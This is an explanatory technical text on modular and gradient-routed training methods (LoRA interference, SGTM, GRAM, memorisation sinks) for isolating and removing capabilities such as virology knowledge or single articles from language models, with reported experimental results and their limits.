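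### Two skills in one adapter

The two-dimensional example can show how skills interfere inside a shared adapter. Its rank-1 adapter turned $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 1)$. Suppose a second skill requires $(0, 1)$ to become $(1, 1)$ as well. The two together need this change to $W_0$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A rank-1 adapter can't produce a $2 \times 2$ update with ones off the diagonal and zeros on it. If $B = (b_1, b_2)$ and $A = (a_1, a_2)$, the off-diagonal entries require $b_1 a_2 = 1$ and $b_2 a_1 = 1$. Multiplying these gives $(b_1 a_1)(b_2 a_2) = 1$, so neither diagonal entry can be zero. With all four numbers set to 1, for example, the input $(1, 0)$ becomes $(2, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. Training only the two off-diagonal weights of $W_0$ would have produced the correct update.

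*Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) argues that tasks conflict more often in a low-rank adapter because it has fewer directions to accommodate them. It proposes making the tasks' gradients orthogonal within the adapter during training.

Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Not Enough*, tested interference in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers attached LoRA adapters to the experts and trained them on Python code mixed with biomedical text. In Phi-tiny-MoE, the router already sent the two kinds of text to almost entirely different experts, with an average overlap of 5.6%. Yet perplexity on code was 392 after training on code alone and 1,075 when half of the training examples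 were biomedical.

Some of this harm came from seeing less code. In a second model, OLMoE, the researchers mixed code with maths and compared this with training on the same reduced amount of code alone. Perplexity on code was 28.5 with the full amount of code, 35.4 with half as much, and 40.5 when maths replaced the missing half. Interference from the maths could therefore explain about 40% of the increase from 28.5 to 40.5, and the lack of code explains the rest.

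Chowdhury and colleagues blame nearly orthogonal gradients that compete for the same few directions. They measured a cosine of −0.002 between the adapter gradients for code and biomedical text. This is weak support for their explanation, because a small gradient step on biomedical text changes the loss on code by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{code}} \approx -\eta \, g_{\text{code}} \cdot g_{\text{bio}}$$

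and for orthogonal gradients the right-hand side is zero. Long, unrelated vectors are usually close to orthogonal anyway. The harm must come from something this measurement misses, such as larger steps, the optimiser's rescaling of gradients or the way $A$ and $B$ multiply each other.

The evidence for their method, SpawnLoRA, is stronger than the evidence for their diagnosis of the problem. When the two kinds of data conflict, SpawnLoRA adds more small adapters inside an expert. Each has a gate that sets its strength for every input and can switch it off. On OLMoE with code and maths, this removed 83% of the increase in perplexity when maths made up a fifth of the data, and 44% when it made up half. Giving ordinary LoRA the same number of weights by raising its rank from 16 to 17 removed only 6% and 2%. On Phi-tiny-MoE, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

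In the hardest test on OLMoE, the base model wrote valid Python syntax 88% of the time. This fell to 22% with a shared adapter and 30% with SpawnLoRA, even though both had trained partly on Python. Detaching the adapters would restore the 88% but also remove everything the model had learned from the biomedical text.

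## Sending different training data to different weights

With plain freezing, everything the model learns from the fine-tuning data goes into the same trainable part. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a company's support emails to teach it about a product, and some of the emails contain customers' medical details. Resetting the trainable part would remove both the medical details and the product knowledge. Deleting those emails before training avoids this, but only if the developer can find them all.

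Gradient routing gives each training example its own mask. For a batch of $n$ examples, where example $i$ has loss $L_i$ and mask $b_i$, the update with plain SGD is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i \, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta}$$

The developer could use one mask for emails with medical details and another for the rest, so that each kind trains its own weights.

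Sending different data to different weights changes the meaning of claim 1 (that only the chosen weights changed). Every weight may have moved by the end of training, so comparing weight files no longer reveals a mistake. The masks guarantee only that an example adds nothing directly to the gradient of a weight that its mask excludes. AdamW's running average may still move such a weight on that step, but the average contains only gradients that the masks let through. The guarantee also depends on the example having the correct label.

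### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. They tested a three-step procedure on a transformer with 28 million weights, using 400,000 children's stories. They wanted a model that could handle any story except those about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of the data.

1. *Expand.* Add 64 new neurons to the feed-forward part of each of the first five layers.
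2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch on all the stories. On words typical of the forest stories, the new neurons learn as usual, while a factor below 1 scales the gradients that reach the original neurons in those layers. For "tree" the factor is −0.75, which pushes the original neurons away from predicting the word. For "the", which is common in all the stories, it is about 1.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then repair the damage by training on 64 stories without trees, usually for no more than two steps.

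The researchers also hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones. They compared their procedure with filtering, which deletes the labelled stories and trains a new model on the rest. Whenever labels were missing, their procedure removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

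Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. One ablated model wrote a story in which a girl named Lily meets "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

A larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, had a similar problem. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, slightly more than the 1.69 on text about hazardous biology. After they repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two biology texts, its loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on general text. The model had seen much more general text than biology text in these two stages, which biases the comparison in the method's favour.

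In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) give one reason deletion does so much harm. They wanted to isolate text that a model memorises because it appears many times in the training data. In their first attempt, repeated stories trained one group of feed-forward neurons and all other stories trained the rest. The model was worse in general even with all its neurons in place, because most of them could no longer learn from the repeated stories. Removing the neurons trained on repeated stories made the model worse still, and the harm from removing them grew as training went on.

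They attribute the second problem to co-adaptation. The memorisation neurons contributed to every prediction while the general neurons were being trained, so the general neurons came to depend on them. A gradient mask controls which weights are updated on an example, but not which weights the model uses to process it. This is a direct problem for claim 4 (that removing the chosen weights removes the skill and nothing else).

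Ghosal and colleagues had more success when they also controlled the forward pass. They gave each repeated text its own neurons, switched those neurons off for other texts, and let the remaining neurons learn from everything. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, switching off the text-specific neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, and general performance matched that of normal training.

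### Selective Gradient Masking

A refined version of gradient routing, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also acts on the forward pass. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of each layer, one attention head out of 32 and 64 feed-forward neurons, for knowledge that a developer may want to remove. The researchers call these the forget weights and all the others the retain weights. They divide the training data into three groups:

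| Training data | Forward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights active | Forget weights only |
| Labelled as wanted | Forget weights set to zero | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled | All weights active | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the forget weights to zero. By then, the rest of the model has learned to work without those weights by training on the examples labelled as wanted, which should limit co-adaptation. The unlabelled group contains examples that might be wanted or unwanted, and in practice it holds most of the data.

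SGTM masks the gradients of weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the values that neurons pass on. To see why this matters, take a feed-forward neuron with activation $h_i$. Let $W_{ji}$ be the weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ that carries its signal to entry $j$ of the output, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss at that entry. The backward pass computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j g_j W_{ji} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}} = g_j h_i$$

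Masking the activation gradient sets the first expression to zero. This protects the neuron's incoming weights, whose gradients depend on that expression. But the second expression doesn't contain the first, so the outgoing weight still receives a gradient from the unwanted example. If $g_j$ is 2 and $h_i$ is 3, that gradient is 6.

The activation mask also removes the neuron from the gradient calculation for earlier layers, so weights that should learn from the example receive a distorted gradient. SGTM avoids both problems by completing the backward pass before discarding the gradients of the retain weights. It also masks every layer, while the 2024 procedure let all the data update some layers.

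The distortion hurts performance considerably. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, a model trained with activation masks ended up performing about as well as a filtered model had after 20% of its training. Shilov and colleagues also tried SGTM without masking the outgoing weights, which preserved general knowledge slightly better but worsened the trade-off between keeping and removing knowledge.

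### Removing Spanish when some of it has no label

In the first main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish stories that had no label. For comparison, they trained filtered models on everything except the labelled Spanish stories.

Ablation can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which would exaggerate how much Spanish ability it has lost. So before comparing the models, the researchers trained a correction for each one: a single number per token that raises or lowers that token's probability.

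At every labelling error rate above zero, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but left its English slightly worse. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of training. When the two models were compared at the same level of English, the SGTM model still knew less Spanish. If all the Spanish is labelled, filtering works just as well and takes less compute.

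To express how much the retain weights learn from unlabelled Spanish, the researchers define a measure called leakage. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. For a given SGTM model, they could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. In one run, 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, and the ablated model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

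$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. For the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million weights, leaked more at every labelling error rate.

If this trend continued, SGTM would work better in large models, but a factor of eight in size is a short range to extrapolate from. The researchers also left out the probability correction when they measured leakage. If ablation made the model's Spanish look worse than it was, the true leakage is higher than these figures.

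### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using an automatic classifier's labels for each article's subject. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers added no labelling errors of their own, but articles on other subjects naturally contain some biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

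Losses are hard to interpret, so they converted each one into compute. From models of four sizes they estimated how much compute $C$ a model trained normally on all of Wikipedia needs to reach a given loss. The compute penalty is then

$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{to reach this loss}}}{C_{\text{full normal training}}}$$

A penalty of 38% means that normal training would have reached the same loss with 62% of the compute. A high penalty is the goal for biology.

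| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The filtered models have negative penalties for general knowledge because they trained for as many steps as the normal model, so more of their training text was general. SGTM's penalty relative to the weak filter is therefore larger than 5–6%.

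At any given loss on the other subjects, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter. But all three methods removed at least 95% by this measure, and the weak filter preserved much more medicine and chemistry. A developer with labels this good might reasonably choose the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues argue that filtering would do worse in frontier models, which might learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses.

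The model trained with SGTM also never learned biology well. Its biology penalty was 85% even with the forget weights active. A looser version, which reserved 256 neurons and let all the data update the word embeddings and $W_{\text{down}}$, had a penalty of 30% before ablation and 88% after it. A developer who wants to keep a capable model as well as a restricted one has to accept less complete removal.

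In a recovery test, the researchers fine-tuned every weight of each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the normally trained model. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal representations, needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models 350 each.

A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge matched that of the SGTM model. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so the ablation had probably suppressed some of the knowledge without erasing it. The removal was still far more robust than RMU's.

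### Absorption

SGTM's leakage is low even though unlabelled Spanish can update every weight. Cloud and colleagues proposed an effect called absorption that could explain this. In their account, the labelled examples first build useful features in the forget weights. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

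Suppose a model has output $(u + w)x$, where $u$ is a forget weight and $w$ is a retain weight, and the skill requires $u + w = 1$. In ordinary training from zero, both weights receive the same gradient and end at 0.5, so setting $u$ to zero would leave half the skill. If labelled examples have already raised $u$ to 0.9, the unlabelled examples only need to add 0.1 to the sum. They raise each weight by 0.05, so setting $u$ to zero leaves 5% of the skill.

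This only works if the forget weights take part in predicting unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix, an older method in which labelled forest stories use one feed-forward module and everything else uses another. When some forest stories were unlabelled, removing the forest module made the model no worse at forest stories. This fits the explanation, because the forest module had taken no part in predicting the unlabelled ones.

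Absorption may also extend to related material. In another experiment, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which the researchers hadn't routed.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients themselves. They took a bilingual model trained with complete labels, ran new stories through it without any masks, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights:

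$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

On this measure, Spanish stories mainly updated the forget weights, and English stories mainly updated the retain weights. The forget weights also received much larger updates from Spanish than from English, while English updated the retain weights only slightly more than Spanish did.

That last result is awkward, because if Spanish moves the retain weights almost as much as English does, one might expect those weights to learn Spanish. The researchers suggest that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size. The measurement also comes from a model that had already finished training with every Spanish story labelled, so it doesn't show absorption happening during training with missing labels.

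Other evidence is mixed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did not find such a clear separation of gradients in reinforcement learning experiments. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM that also worked well with missing labels, but its developers say absorption still needs direct investigation. There is good evidence for low leakage in small models, but the explanation for it remains a plausible hypothesis.

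If the forget weights absorb anything that resembles biology, they may also take in medicine and chemistry that the developer wanted to keep. This may partly explain why SGTM's penalty on those subjects was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter.

### Routing during fine-tuning

SGTM masks gradients from the first step of pretraining, the original training on a large body of text. The same masks would work in fine-tuning, where the developer could reserve some existing weights for unwanted examples or add new weights for them. But masking affects only new updates, so it won't gather into one place what the base model has already learned, which is spread through its weights.

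In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of starting routing late. They used the same Wikipedia set-up, but trained normally at first and then switched SGTM on for the rest of training. The model's internal representations of biology and other subjects were much less separate when SGTM covered the last 20% or 40% of training than when it covered 60% or more.

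Greater separation also made biology easier to remove with standard unlearning methods. The researchers tested three, leaving the forget weights in place. For the same increase in biology loss, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the best-separated models as in a normally trained model. With the third method, the damage was only modestly smaller than in the normally trained model.

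These models had been learning biology before routing began, so the result is a warning mainly about subjects the base model already knows. A skill that first appears in the fine-tuning data may be easier to isolate. Ward and colleagues try to isolate such skills by routing examples to new adapters beside a frozen model, which also prevents unlabelled examples from changing the base weights.

### Limits of the SGTM experiments

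The largest model in the SGTM study had 254 million weights, and frontier models are thousands of times larger. The researchers also removed harmless subjects, and biology probably made up more of the text than dangerous material would in a realistic training set. They repeated the Wikipedia experiment with military topics and found similar trends, but at the same scale.

The researchers also measured loss rather than performance on tasks, because the models were too small for exams on hazardous knowledge to give meaningful scores. A high average loss could come from a few tokens that the model predicts extremely badly, so they examined the losses token by token. They found a moderate increase across many biology tokens, which makes that explanation unlikely. It is still unknown whether a large model with a similar increase in loss would fail at practical biology tasks.

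A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, for example by pasting in a textbook chapter. Ablation leaves the model's general ability to read and reason largely intact, so the model may be able to use that knowledge. Models trained on filtered data have this weakness, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to share it.

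## Switching capabilities on and off with modules or adapters

A model trained with SGTM has one removable part, so a developer can offer it with or without the unwanted knowledge. Some developers may want more than two versions. A vetted biosecurity lab might need advanced virology but no hacking skills, a security company might need the reverse, and most users need neither. Roland and colleagues call each combination of skills a capability profile. Four skills that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ profiles, and training a separate large model for each would cost about sixteen times as much as training one.

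A study by AE Studio and Anthropic compares ways to get several capability profiles with less compute. Each experiment uses a large core dataset of general text and a few small auxiliary datasets, one for each skill the developer wants to control.

### The methods

Filtering trains a separate model for each profile, without the auxiliary data for the skills that profile excludes. It is the baseline for the other methods because, if the labels are right, a filtered model was not trained on any of the excluded data.

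GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) trains a single model from scratch. Beside the ordinary feed-forward part of each layer sits one small feed-forward module per skill, and the layer adds up their outputs:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i$ is the module for skill $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when off. On a batch of virology text, the core (all the weights outside the modules) and the virology module both run. The module always learns, but the core learns from only some of these batches (30% in the main small test and 50% in the larger ones). On general text the core always learns, and sometimes a randomly chosen module runs and learns with it. Each module has its own AdamW optimiser, which takes no step when the module isn't learning, so weight decay and old gradients can't change the module's weights.

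FT-LoRA first trains a model on core data only, then freezes it and trains one LoRA adapter per skill, mixing in some core data. FT-Full also starts from a core-only model, but it fine-tunes every weight of a separate copy for each skill. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that further trains a model already trained on everything, to make its predictions on excluded text as uncertain as possible while preserving its performance on the rest.

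If the labels are correct, the frozen weights in FT-LoRA have never received a gradient from virology text, whereas GRAM's core weights have. How well GRAM isolates a skill can therefore only be determined by experiment.

### Measuring what a model has lost

Roland and colleagues convert each loss into a compute ratio, which is close to one minus the compute penalty in the SGTM experiments. They train a normal model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss after $s$ steps. Running the curve backwards turns another model's loss into a number of steps, and that model's compute ratio is

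$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of this model})}{L^{-1}(\text{final loss of the normal model})}$$

Suppose the normal model trains for 20,000 steps and reaches a loss of 3.0 on virology text after 10,000. If a GRAM model also has a loss of 3.0 on virology text with its virology module off, its compute ratio is 0.5.

The researchers report the average ratio in four cases: on core data, on the skills a profile includes ("retain"), on the skills it excludes ("forget"), and on the excluded skills after a recovery test ("elicited forget"). The first two averages should be near 1 and the last two should be low. Even a filtered model scores well above zero on most excluded skills, because it learns much of what it needs to predict specialist text from general text.

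### Story topics

The first test used models with 26 million weights and two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics were the switchable skills: alien encounters, deadlines, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table shows averages over five profiles, one with no extra topic and four with one extra topic each. It includes DEMix, which has separate modules but no shared core module.

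| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| FT-Full | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM closely matched filtering on all four measures. FT-LoRA had a lower forget score, but it also did worse on the core stories, so part of its apparent advantage comes from being a weaker model overall. MaxEnt lost almost all of its effect in the recovery test. DEMix did badly on every measure because each module had to learn basic English from its own small share of the data.

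The effect was easy to see in the alien stories. The researchers gave the model an opening in which Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. He found a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Some topics were much easier to separate than others. Roland and colleagues found that with every module switched off, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.61 on deadlines but 0.90 on bygone eras. The filtered model's ratios were almost the same (0.64 and 0.90), so a model evidently learns most of what it needs for stories about bygone eras from the other stories.

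The share of auxiliary batches that update the core controls a trade-off between performance and isolation. When the researchers raised it from none to all, the retain score rose from 0.88 to 1.04 and the core score from 0.90 to 0.97, but the forget score also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. Strict isolation therefore lowers the retain and core scores even in a toy setting. When the number of switchable topics increased from four to 20, GRAM's core score stayed at about 0.88 and its forget scores remained well below its retain scores.

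### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The switchable skills were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each accounted for about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. In the recovery test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on half a million tokens of excluded text for up to 200 passes and kept the best result.

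| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Elicited forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Filtering needed five training runs for these five profiles, while GRAM and FT-LoRA each used as much compute as a single run. FT-Full performed about as well as they did but needed a separate full-sized model for each profile.

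These figures give little reason to prefer GRAM to adapters. FT-LoRA retained the included skills about equally well and resisted retraining slightly better. The researchers caution that their set-up favours adapters, because the auxiliary datasets were small enough for an adapter's limited capacity. In an earlier abstract, which called the method GR-MoE, they reported that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA.

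GRAM probably outperformed filtering on retained skills partly because it sampled the auxiliary data at three to four times the normal rate. The higher rate was meant to make up for a shortcut in the training code, which pooled gradients from different batches in a way that weakened what the modules learned.

The forget score is also an average over subjects that differ widely. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The model could barely predict Lisp without the Lisp module, but without the cybersecurity module it still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as the normal model did after three-quarters of its training, presumably because other papers and ordinary code cover much of the same material.

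### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, increasing the training data in proportion. These are the compute ratios on the excluded skills for the profile that includes only virology:

| Model size | Filtering: forget | GRAM: forget | FT-LoRA: forget | Filtering: elicited | GRAM: elicited | FT-LoRA: elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
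| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

As models grow, GRAM and FT-LoRA stay close to filtering, and removal appears to become more thorough and more durable. The recovery test exaggerates the trend in durability because it always used half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the data on each skill for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker who used more data on larger models would recover more.

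Even as the compute ratio falls, larger models are still better in absolute terms at the skills they are supposed to lack, as Roland and colleagues point out. For misuse, that absolute level matters more than the gap between the model and a normal one of the same size.

At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on virology, the retained skill, jumped to 1.51, out of line with the other results. For that run, the researchers had removed the gradient-pooling shortcut but kept the extra auxiliary data that compensated for it. At smaller sizes, they had chosen the amount of extra data partly to make GRAM resemble filtering, so GRAM's close match to filtering on retained skills is weaker evidence than its match on excluded ones. They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights.

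### Switching on several skills at once

GRAM and FT-LoRA perform differently when a profile includes more than one skill. The researchers compared the 800-million-weight models with only the virology component on and with all four components on.

| Text | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | FT-LoRA, virology on | FT-LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
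| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

Adding the other three adapters cut FT-LoRA's virology score from 0.95 to 0.78. Its cybersecurity score with all four adapters on was barely higher than with the cybersecurity adapter off. GRAM's modules combined much better, even though GRAM had never trained with more than one module on. However, its core score fell by 0.06.

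Other work confirms that adding up adapters is risky. When several adapters are on, a matrix produces

$$\left(W_0 + \sum_i B_i A_i\right) x = W_0 x + \sum_i B_i A_i x$$

so virology text also picks up the output of the cybersecurity, physics and Lisp adapters, none of which trained alongside the virology adapter. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) traces part of the problem to the lack of any restriction on which directions each adapter writes to. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy on maths word problems from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming problems from 62.8% to 44.5%. When one of the four adapters was defective, the loss on word problems roughly doubled. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) limits how far each adapter may change the strongest directions of the base matrix, and this reduced the average loss from merging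 from 20 points to 5.

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) found that strictly enforcing orthogonality between the adapters' updates was not enough to keep their meanings separate, for example the identity of an object and the style of a picture. Later layers still receive both adapters' outputs, so two updates that don't overlap in one matrix can interfere in those layers.

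GRAM also adds up its modules' outputs, so addition alone can't explain the difference. The shape of the modules probably can't explain it either. In models with 100 million weights, replacing GRAM's modules with LoRA adapters, or FT-LoRA's adapters with modules, made little difference to how well each method worked. If that also holds when several components are on, the cause must be the training procedure.

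GRAM's modules may combine better because a random module is sometimes switched on during core training. In the story experiment, training the core without this step gave a core score of 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module was on in roughly half the core batches, both scores were about 0.93. When one was on in every core batch, the core came to depend on the modules, and its score without them fell to 0.79. FT-LoRA's core is frozen, so it can't adapt to the adapters in this way. But the story experiment never had more than one module on at a time, so it did not test combinations, and Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage.

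### When half the labels are missing

The other difference appeared when the researchers trained models with 400 million weights and hid the labels of half the training data. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated all the unlabelled text as core data. GRAM ran and trained every module on it, which makes absorption possible.

GRAM's forget score was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA. Its core score was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

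In the recovery test, fine-tuning on half a million tokens raised GRAM's forget score to 0.76, while filtering stayed at 0.85 and FT-LoRA rose only to 0.86. GRAM still did better, but it lost about two-thirds of its advantage. The unlabelled text had apparently left more in the core than the first score suggested.

The unlabelled half of the data was also chosen at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, such as a discussion of viruses that avoids technical vocabulary, and those might be too different from the labelled text for the right module to absorb them.

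### Turning a skill up gradually

A module doesn't have to be fully on or off. Roland and colleagues multiplied the output of one module by a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and left the other modules off:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + t \, E_i(h)$$

As $t$ increased, the compute ratio on that module's subject rose steadily to about 1, while the ratio on core text stayed flat. The same happened for all four subjects, with both GRAM modules and LoRA adapters.

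A developer could use such a dial to give some users partial access. However, the experiment measured only how well the model predicts text. If a setting gives a compute ratio of 0.8 on virology, the developer cannot tell from that ratio which questions about viruses the model can answer, and these might include a dangerous one.

### Removing a single article

Separate modules are practical for four subjects or twenty, but not for millions of documents whose authors might later ask for their removal. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended their earlier work on memorisation neurons to this problem. Each layer of their model has 500 shared neurons that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Every Wikipedia article switches on its own set of 100 sinks, which a random-number generator picks using the article's title as its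 starting point. All six million articles share the same pool, but any two have on average only one or two sinks per layer in common.

The shared neurons learn from every article, whereas GRAM limits how often auxiliary text can update the core. Ghosal and colleagues rely on interference to keep facts from single articles mostly in the sinks. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from all the other articles constantly disturb what the shared neurons learn about it. They disturb the sinks much less, so the sinks learn the fact first and, much as in absorption, leave little for the shared neurons to learn.

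To test whether a model with one billion weights knew a fact, the researchers compared the probability of the right answer with the average probability of several plausible wrong ones:

$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(\text{right answer})}{\text{average } P(\text{wrong answer})}$$

They also adjusted for the length of each answer. They then replaced the article's sinks with those of the most similar other article. The truth ratio fell sharply for most facts found only in the removed article and hardly changed for facts that other articles also contain. The model could still predict some facts from the removed article, but so could a model retrained without it. Two standard unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

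The approach also worked for the Harry Potter books, which the researchers treated as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web pages. Given the opening words of the first book, the model produced a jumble of characters and places from the series when the right sinks were on, and wrote about a city council meeting when they were off. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it relearned them at about the same pace as a model that had never seen them, whereas fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method. On four general benchmarks, the model scored 56.0%, as good as an ordinary transformer's 55.5%.

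In these tests the sinks' weights were still in the model file. Anyone who had the model and the article's title could regenerate the list of sinks and switch them back on. Setting the weights to zero would prevent that, but each deletion would also remove about 1.25% of every other article's sinks. After a hundred deletions, a typical article would keep about $0.9875^{100} \approx 28\%$ of its sinks. The method therefore suits a developer who controls the running model and receives many removal requests better than one who publishes the weights.

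The developer must also decide before training what counts as a source, since a model with sinks for each article can't cleanly remove one author's work if that work is spread across many articles.

### Does switching a module off control access?

A developer who runs the model can guarantee that a module is off. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) distinguishes this guarantee from the claim that the model lacks the skill when the module is off. Huang and Singh froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, added 16 private experts to each of its last two layers, and trained only these experts on examples of using software tools. The router can use them only if a trusted setting outside the prompt allows it. In 96 test cases where access should have been denied, including some with prompts that imitated administrators, no private expert ran.

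The experts' effect on the model's abilities was less consistent. They raised scores from 56% to 61% on one test and from 51% to 72% on another, but made no difference on a third. A LoRA adapter of the same size did about as well on the second test. But when Huang and Singh put a similar switch on the adapter, it still ran 1,225 times while access was denied. Those runs were a tiny fraction of its normal use and may just be due to a flaw in their code, but they are a reason to check a switch by recording what runs.

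An excluded skill may remain available through the core. Judging by the cybersecurity figures, this already seems to be a problem for subjects close to general knowledge. Filtering has the same weakness. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some skills may be too entangled for any method to separate. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

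Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder case. A developer could delete the dangerous modules before release, and in a July 2026 statement Anthropic listed modular training among possibly promising ways to make such models safer. But anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it indefinitely, and Roland and colleagues expect that training on much more data would partly restore the capability even in filtered models. Some of the virology text in their experiments came from a public repository of papers.

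A user could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with SGTM. For hosted models, Roland and colleagues reply that the developer can monitor prompts for such material and that supplying it takes the user extra effort and compute. Neither monitoring nor the developer's switch protects a downloaded model.

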